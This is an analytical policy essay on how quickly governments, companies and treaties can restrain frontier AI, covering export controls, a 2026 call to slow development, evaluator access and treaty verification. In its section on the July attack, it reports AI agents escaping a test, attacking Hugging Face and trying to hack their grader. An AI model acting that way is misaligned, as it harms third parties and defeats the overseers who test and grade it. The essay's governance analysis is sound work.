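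Critics argue that the controls help China develop its chip industry faster. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, thinks they may help Huawei and its rival Cambricon in a way subsidies never could. The argument rests on reasoning about investments and markets more than on measurement, but it is plausible, because Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have a reason to buy local chips and improve the software for them. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment work against that effect. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important machines, introduced their own controls in 2023.

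The controls probably delayed Chinese AI by months rather than years. That could still matter if the gap between the first AGI and the next is as short as Yudkowsky expects, but the controls lengthen that gap only if the second developer is Chinese.

### Fast measures that can vanish fast

The chip controls resemble a step in a cumulative process in some ways. The United States could act without waiting for a treaty, each restriction had some effect on its own, and two allies added their own within a year. Even a control that lasts only three months keeps some chips out of China during that time. But chips sold while a control is relaxed can be used to train models for years after officials tighten it again.

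The simple model of lateness gives a rough estimate of the value of permanence. Suppose a fast control worth 20 points takes effect in year 1, while a rule made by the ordinary procedure provides the same protection from year 5 and stays in place. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in ten years, the slow rule is worth 10 points, and the fast control must survive until year 6 to match it. The core of the 2022 controls has lasted just over four years, fairly close to the five years needed. The halt to H20 sales lasted three months and would have been worth half a point.

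Ordinary rules last longer partly because an agency must follow the same slow procedure to repeal them as to issue them. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1983 that the government had not justified the change. Nobody can use that kind of lawsuit to stop the bureau from permitting chip sales. A government could get some of the speed and some of the durability by issuing a fast control first and, while it is in force, passing a law that makes the control harder to undo.

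It is more doubtful that the controls count as progress in a *pivotal* process. They slow some developers of dangerous AI but do not yet restrain the leading ones. They may also make China, whose cooperation would be essential to any worldwide halt, less willing to trust American proposals. But officials have learned to classify chips and track some of their buyers, which would help if governments later agreed to monitor chips under a treaty. On balance, the controls seem to be useful preparation that provides little protection by itself.

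### Drafting rules with AI

If slow paperwork causes much of the delay, AI might remove that delay. In January 2026 ProPublica reported in "Government by AI?" that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini's part taking about 20 minutes. The department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. According to meeting notes, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said rules did not have to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough". During one demonstration, Gemini produced a document that lacked the actual text of the regulation.

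AI can plausibly shorten any step that is mainly reading and writing. It can summarise research, prepare an economic analysis, sort thousands of comments and draft replies. Late-2026 models are much better at this than those the department tried. How much time this would save is uncertain, because GAO found in 2009 that agencies kept little data on how long each part of their work took. If drafting and analysis took one year of a four-year rulemaking, doing them in a month would still leave a process of more than three years.

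Some of the waiting would remain even if AI wrote everything instantly. The 60-day comment period and the 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect add up to four months, and two full White House reviews could bring the total to ten. Congress or the president could shorten these periods, but people would then have less chance to object. Departments also use the reviews to settle disagreements, and an official who opposes a rule will not necessarily agree faster because the draft arrived sooner. Changing priorities and the need to satisfy the courts were among the main causes of delay in workplace safety rules.

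AI could make lawsuits more common. Judges expect an agency to have considered the evidence and the serious objections, so an invented source or an unexplained number in an AI draft could give opponents a way to overturn the rule. Companies and campaigners can also use AI to write legal briefs and to send long technical comments that the agency has to answer. A rule that took two months to draft and then spent three years in court might protect people no sooner than one the agency prepared more carefully.

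## The 2026 call to slow AI development

AI companies can slow down without waiting for a legislature or an agency. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to do so, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed the same day. Over the next twelve weeks, Anthropic let outside evaluators into its offices and postponed a training run, and the White House obtained a set of promises. The United States still had no new law limiting the pace of AI development.

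### The attack and the resignation

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei later described the attackers as a swarm of AI agents that went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI announced in August that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

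Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81" (September 2026). The news had broken by 9 September and set off a surge of anger among the public and in Congress. Amodei published his essay three days later, though Berkowitz notes that it may not have been a direct response.

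Critch hoped that a surprising demonstration of AI's abilities would persuade influential outsiders to act. The attack on Hugging Face was such a demonstration, and about two months later the heads of the leading companies jointly called for restraint. The resignation probably helped, because it gave the public a person to listen to and a much simpler story than a flaw in a test environment.

### What Amodei asked for

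In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building the next AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the July attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better than the first could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

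That puts the danger between March and September 2027. People could probably recover from a botnet, so this is not quite a deadline in the sense used in the pivotal act debate, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing after that.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believed that one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

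His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices, examine how it trains its models and report incidents. Banking has a precedent, as government supervisors sometimes work among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

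For the third step, he described a ladder of agreements, from easiest to hardest to reach (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. The hardest would be a "full pacing", or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of development.

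The easy agreements on this ladder would do little about the danger Amodei was warning of. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be worth having, but it would not stop a swarm of agents from taking over the internet. The speed limit would help more directly, and he argued that countries could accept one because they would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent. But START I took nine years to negotiate even though satellites could count missile silos, and a limit on self-improvement would be harder to verify because the work happens on computers inside a company.

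### Who agreed, and to what

Altman promised the most of those who answered on the first day. He agreed about pacing the frontier, called the embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said his company did not need to wait for a law before working on safety. Musk replied "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing. He had a business interest in good relations with Anthropic, which was renting a great deal of data centre capacity from him.

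Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. After the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to pass a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let officials stop unsafe ones.

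Amodei calls his theory of how voluntary measures spread a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This process needs no legislature and moves as fast as companies hire. It works best when the company setting the example is in the lead, and he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

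The mechanism seems to suit some practices better than others. A competitor can copy an evaluation team at modest cost, and doing so may help it recruit better staff, but if it copies a delay, it may lose customers to companies that don't. Berkowitz recalls that Anthropic had gone back and forth on whether slowing down alone does any good.

### Washington's answer

The US government answered almost as fast as the companies. David Sacks, who had designed the Trump administration's hands-off policy on AI, replied on the evening of 12 September that Anthropic and its rivals *were* the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. The next day President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, citing competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium on two television programmes and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders,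 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

Sacks had a point about the steps a company can take alone. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei's second step needed the government's help. Saunders reports that members of Congress had already written a bill to allow such cooperation. The House leadership instead scheduled a vote that week on who should pay for the electrical equipment that data centres need.

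On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House and announced an accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort.

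The text says it "may make sense" to turn the promises into laws over time, but until that happens, no agency can fine a company just for breaking them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Trump told reporters that the accord was almost like a constitution (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves.

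Huang had rejected pacing two weeks earlier, but he could sign the accord because the companies were promising better supervision, not slower progress. His signature suggests how far the accord was from what Amodei had asked for. The partial test ban and the Chernobyl conventions had also left out the hardest questions, but they at least bound the countries that ratified them. Amodei said at the White House that the technology had very real risks and that how to address them was still under discussion.

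Congress did not limit frontier development in the following ten weeks either. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, told Huamani and Chan that within days senators from both parties began advancing different forms of oversight. By December, neither these nor the June proposal to override state AI laws and require audits had become law.

On 30 November, 79 days after his first essay, Amodei published the second, proposing five elements for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government testers or licensed private ones could block a model's release and its further training inside the company. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would impose a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help to build the next one. It would also forbid companies to train or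 deploy models above certain capability levels until their safety work had caught up. He wanted the states to remain free to go further.

These proposals would do much more than the September accord. They had no obvious sponsor when he published them, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

### Talks with China

International talks also moved quickly at first. Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September. The US government then announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (Axios, September 2026). Amodei welcomed the channel as a step towards the international coordination he wanted.

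Such a channel could be valuable if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because the attacked country's government might otherwise mistake the attack for a deliberate one. It resembles the 1963 hotline in that respect. The Chernobyl convention went further by obliging countries to report an accident. Without such a duty, a government will probably be slowest to report the most embarrassing incidents, as the Soviet Union was in 1986.

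Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, and China wrote in its account that AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, "The AI arms race has a new front"). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement (November 2026, "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI").

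An agreement on military decisions would belong near the bottom of Amodei's ladder, with the bans on particular uses. The two governments announced nothing about testing models before release or limiting self-improvement, but within about two months they had gone from a general rivalry to a dialogue, a channel and a second conversation between their leaders. Negotiators would need such contacts to reach a harder agreement.

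### Evaluators in the building

The promise of embedded evaluators was the first to produce visible results. Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

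A METR team had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October, day 33, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive findings from what the team publishes.

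The writer SE Gyges had argued in advance, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR could not be a meaningful check because it had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke its access at any time. METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges suggested that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is also weaker than it sounds, because a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank.

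METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large report since the pledge, gives both sides some support. The report, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This was unflattering for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster.

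That is a reasonable motive, since publishing ways to speed up progress would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

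METR's team worked on the report for 11 weeks between August and October, so it had started before Amodei wrote his essay, and the report is not purely a product of the September pledge. The pledge extended an existing relationship, which may explain why it produced a report within weeks. A regulator that had to recruit evaluators, write their contracts and decide what they could see would have taken much longer.

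### Whether development slowed

METR reviewed the company's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate that the pace doubled depends heavily on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

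Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation is weak evidence because it relies on a figure that could be 1.1 or 2.9, but its direction supports Amodei's first reason for concern.

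The study ended too early to measure the effect of the call to slow down. The models that companies released afterwards are better evidence, and they show no general slowdown. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on one widely used index of capability in late October, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second on it in November. OpenAI had thus released an improved version of the model it had slowed down in August.

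On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run ("GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date"). The test had no active defenders and ran with the model's safeguards off, so it does not show that the released product could do this to a well-defended company. But Amodei's warning about the internet depended on AI's hacking ability, which was still improving quickly.

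These releases don't disprove the companies' claims. Altman had written that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and Amodei also expected it to seem fast. Nobody can observe how fast the companies would have gone without the September promises, so a promise to go slower than otherwise is very hard to check unless the companies also announce specific delays.

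On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, to improve alignment and the security of its weights. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers would not use the model to make future models more capable, although they could use it for safety work. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities teams to safety and security teams, and more than 100 others were following.

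Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The delay is still large for an industry in which he thought the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh mentions that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors did not seem to think the company was giving up its position. They may also have thought the measures would change little.

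If Anthropic was advancing at twice its former pace, it gained about 79 extra days of progress at the old pace in the 79 days between the two essays. Halting all research for six weeks would have lost 84 such days, roughly canceling the gain. But Anthropic postponed only one stage in building one model while other research continued, so the postponement must have had a smaller effect.

The 14-day wait is weaker still. If a company finished a frontier model every four months, its researchers would go without the newest model for about an eighth of the time, and could use the previous one meanwhile. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for the law would raise that to between half and three quarters.

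How much one company's delay reduces the overall danger depends on its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by one of several roughly equal competitors achieves almost nothing unless others join. In practice, a pause may still matter because researchers can publish the safety work they do during it, and because Anthropic would otherwise have had its next model to help build the one after.

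### Who would set the pace

Several critics accepted that AI was dangerous but did not want these companies to decide how to restrain it. Dave Karpf, who has written about technology executives for years, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic, even if Amodei sincerely believed in slowing down. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

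Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected most strongly to the antitrust waivers. With a waiver, a handful of powerful laboratories in one country could agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. He did not think commercially allied companies should write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere is a smaller competitor, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome, but the objection doesn't depend on his motives, because companies that may lawfully agree to slow down can use the same meetings to keep out newcomers.

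A government could reduce that danger by approving the terms of any agreement, publishing them and giving the waiver an expiry date. But these safeguards take time, and a waiver is meant to let companies coordinate sooner than a law could make them. The more carefully officials supervise the agreement, the more it resembles ordinary regulation. Altman thinks companies need not wait for a waiver, which would avoid this problem for evaluators and safety tests but not for a joint limit on speed.

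Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" given the state of the world, because it would need so much cooperation between companies and between countries. She suggested measures that depend less on trust, such as making companies liable for the risks of their products and limiting data centres' access to electricity and water. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that audits would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies published exactly what they were committing to. She also wanted more work on scientifically valid tests, without which there would be little to enforce even under a strict law.

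### The call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines had already asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with robust means of enforcement. More than 200 prominent people published it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI. The Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the call in a speech to the assembly. Its suggested prohibitions included AI systems copying themselves without permission and the use of AI to control nuclear weapons.

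With less than four weeks left, governments had not reached such an agreement. The closest thing to one was the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described, which involved two countries and had no published text or means of enforcement. In August 2025, before the call, the General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. These can inform an agreement but have no power to forbid anything.

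The fifteen-month schedule was ambitious but not absurd. Governments agreed on rules for reporting nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, but the red lines call included enforcement, which is harder to negotiate than reporting. The call also came ten months before the attack on Hugging Face, so for most of the fifteen months governments had a warning from experts but no frightening event to respond to.

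### The speed of promises and the speed of limits

Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The events of autumn 2026 only partly fit this comparison. The table counts the days from his essay of 12 September.

| Result | Days after the essay | Whether it binds anyone |
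|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and xAI's leaders endorse pacing | 0 | No |
| Trump and the Speaker of the House reject a slowdown | 1 | No |
| Anthropic picks Accenture as an evaluator | 6 | No law requires it |
| White House accord | 17 | "Morally", according to Trump |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel announced | By 18 | No limit on AI development |
| METR team gets access at Anthropic | 33 | No law requires it |
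| Trump and Xi discuss guardrails in Shenzhen | Between 50 and 79 | No published limit |
| Anthropic announces a training delay and a waiting period | 79 | No, the company can end them |
| Federal limit on frontier development | None by day 84 | – |

Washington took a day to refuse the slowdown and 17 days to put together a weaker accord. The accord lacked limits on speed because the president did not want them, not because institutions were slow. Slowness would have become the main obstacle only after he or Congress had decided in favour of limits, when somebody would have had to define a frontier model, choose the limits and find staff to enforce them.

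The enforceable rules due soonest came from older efforts. New York's reporting duties take effect on 1 January 2027, day 111, because legislators introduced the bill in March 2025. The EU's power to order a dangerous model off the market began in August 2026 and goes back to a 2021 proposal. None of those legislators knew about the Hugging Face attack, but they had started early enough for their laws to be in force, or nearly so, when the warning came.

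A federal law has no such head start. In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) expects the rules to take shape under the new Congress. If members introduced Amodei's five proposals in the first week and Congress passed them as quickly as California's legislature passed SB 53, the bill would reach the president in mid-September 2027, about when the 12 months in Amodei's warning run out. An agency would still have to write the detailed rules, unless the law itself set the limits.

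## How long a treaty to halt superintelligence would take

A federal law would bind only the developers that the United States can reach. To stop everyone, governments would need a treaty, and MIRI's governance team has drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt on work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The halt could last for decades, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

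### What the draft would require

Countries would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

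The limit is low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 would achieve what more than 4 × 10²⁴ achieved in August 2025. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ for its V3 model, so a limit meant to fall just below the best models of 2025 would now let developers match some of them. The treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

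Chips are the easiest part of AI development to inspect. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep smaller groups at home without posing much of a threat, because even 16 H100s running at a realistic speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

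The main text gives countries 120 days after entry into force to register and consolidate these clusters. The draft's appendix on finding chips gives a more cautious estimate. Inspectors would be watching clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. Most chips are in a few very large data centres, which are hard to hide because each H100 draws about as much power as an average American home. Most of the protection would therefore arrive within days. The slower part of the search still matters, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the training limit in 12 days.

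The draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limit on training ineffective. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. This answers Yudkowsky's question to Critch about how a pivotal process would deal with a country that refused to submit. A pivotal process may therefore end in the same violence as a pivotal act, although many governments would have agreed to the rules beforehand.

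### Which steps need both countries

Scher and colleagues list measures that could begin immediately and sketch six stages, from early declarations to the safe development of superintelligence, but they don't date the stages. The table sorts the main steps by who has to act and how much protection each would provide on its own.

| Step | When | Who has to act | Protection by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
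| Better security at AI companies | Now | Either country | Some, against theft of models |
| Mapping chips and data centres | Now | Either country | Little, but it speeds up later steps |
| Research on verification | Now | Either country | None until inspectors use it |
| Hotline for AI incidents | Now | Both | Some, against misunderstandings |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Second stage | Both | Little |
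| Limit on training, with monitored chips | Fourth stage | Both, then all other capable countries | A great deal, though better algorithms erode it |
| Ban on research that advances AI | Fourth stage | Both, then all other capable countries | Some, and it preserves the limit on training |

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. So the treaty is a threshold process until both countries join, and after that each new member adds time.

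By December 2026 the two governments had a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which roughly correspond to items from the first two stages. American officials had also learned to track some chips through export controls. The governments' announcements did not include declarations of data centres or advance notice of training runs.

The draft is also out of date in a more serious way. Scher and colleagues assumed in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR has since attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. Little more than a year of delay has made the treaty more difficult, because it would probably now have to restrict what existing models do as well. Scher and colleagues think that is much harder to verify than whether someone is training a new model.

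### How long verification would take to develop

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) said research on verifying chip use was still at an early stage. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, while chips that only run a finished model need to communicate much less. This method would stop working if developers learned to train models over slow connections. Another method is to rerun a sample of the work a data centre has declared and check that the results match.

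Devices fitted to chips could also report how the chips are used, but they would have to resist tampering by the governments that own the chips. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that such devices would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be ready in months. They add one or two years to fit the devices to existing chips, if inspectors already know where the chips are, for a total of three to seven years. By late 2025, they had seen no significant progress since the estimate.

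A treaty could take effect before these devices are ready if inspectors stayed in the data centres and any chips they could not check remained off. This would be more expensive and more intrusive, and the Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors in the 1940s and again in 1963. Governments that start researching the devices before they negotiate could therefore save themselves a lot of trouble.

The research ban has no comparable solution, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new algorithm. Scher called verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and the small number of people at the frontier makes monitoring easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

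### A four-year forecast from 2023

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, forecast how long a similar treaty would take. It would also regulate large training runs and include both the United States and China. He expected a signed agreement about four years after policymakers and the public in both countries had a "risk awareness moment", with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years. After such a moment, people are worried enough about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable.

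Guest began with the average time five groups of past agreements had taken and gave most weight to the group he thought most relevant.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on the main categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
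| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Those on security that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is

0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years

Guest shortened this to four years, mainly because frightened leaders would hurry. The inspection agreements account for two fifths of the average, although they were timed until entry into force and the others only until signature. Without them the average would be 3.3 years. There may be a larger bias in the other direction, because the average leaves out negotiations that failed, such as those over the Baruch Plan. It therefore measures how long successful negotiations take, but not the chance of success.

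Guest estimated the likelihood separately. If the moment came and advocates pushed hard for a treaty, he saw a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would agree on a proposal. If they did, he saw a 70 per cent chance of serious negotiations with China, which makes the chance of both about 40 per cent. He based the 60 and 70 per cent figures on his own judgement because he could find no data on how often countries conclude the agreements they propose.

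He also gave a 70 per cent chance that within six months of signature the agreement would be in force or countries would mostly be following it anyway. The partial test ban took less time than that to enter into force, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspections like those in the draft, took more than four years, from its opening for signature in January 1993 to April 1997.

Another researcher extended Guest's forecast later in 2023. The researcher first guessed that frightened governments would need only one or two years, perhaps by agreeing in principle and settling the details afterwards, but used Guest's four years because Guest had studied the question more closely. After adding about six months for the first inspections, the researcher estimated at least a 40 per cent chance overall of having a treaty in place while it could still help.

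Guest counts the time to a treaty from a risk awareness moment among policymakers. It is doubtful that this moment has come, since the alarm of September 2026 moved the public and several company leaders but not President Trump. The follow-up had put the chance of such a moment by 2026 at 60 per cent. If September 2026 was the moment after all, Guest's central estimate for a signature is September 2030, with an interval from 2028 to 2034.

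Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gives a rough idea of whether a treaty on those dates would come in time. Suppose that the deadline is the arrival of the AI he describes, that his probability for each presidential term is spread evenly over that term, and that the treaty enters into force six months after signature. The treaty would then have about a 70 per cent chance of being in time if it took two years to sign, 53 per cent if it took four, and 30 per cent if it took eight. If there is only a 40 per cent chance of serious talks, the chance that a four-year treaty protects people is about one in five. Halving the negotiating time would raise that only to a little over one in four, because the larger obstacle is getting the talks started.

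### How compute growth wears an agreement down

A treaty that arrives in time also has to last. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. Before the halt it advances at the speed

*a* + *δ* × *G*

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan sets *δ* at 10.6 per cent, which makes learning from the leader the source of 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If the follower secretly resumes while the leader stands still, there is less and less left to learn as the gap closes. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, not six.

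The gap stays the same while both countries comply, but their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, so each country's potential research speed doubles every year. The time a country needs to catch up by cheating therefore falls from 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. This is the *response window*, the time the other country has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

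Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to comply. In his example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the strategic future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, so each country gets

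(1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause

(1 − 0.4) × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race

By the same method, a country that cheats undetected receives 3.2, and the country it deceives receives 0.6. Without monitoring, cheating is always the better choice.

Let *m* be the average rate, per month, at which monitoring would expose a cheat, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that is caught ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating then stops being worthwhile when

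*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* ≈ 0.383/*w*

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, while cooperating instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. That much monitoring prevents cheating only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. In this model, the window falls below that after 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to prevent cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperating raises it.

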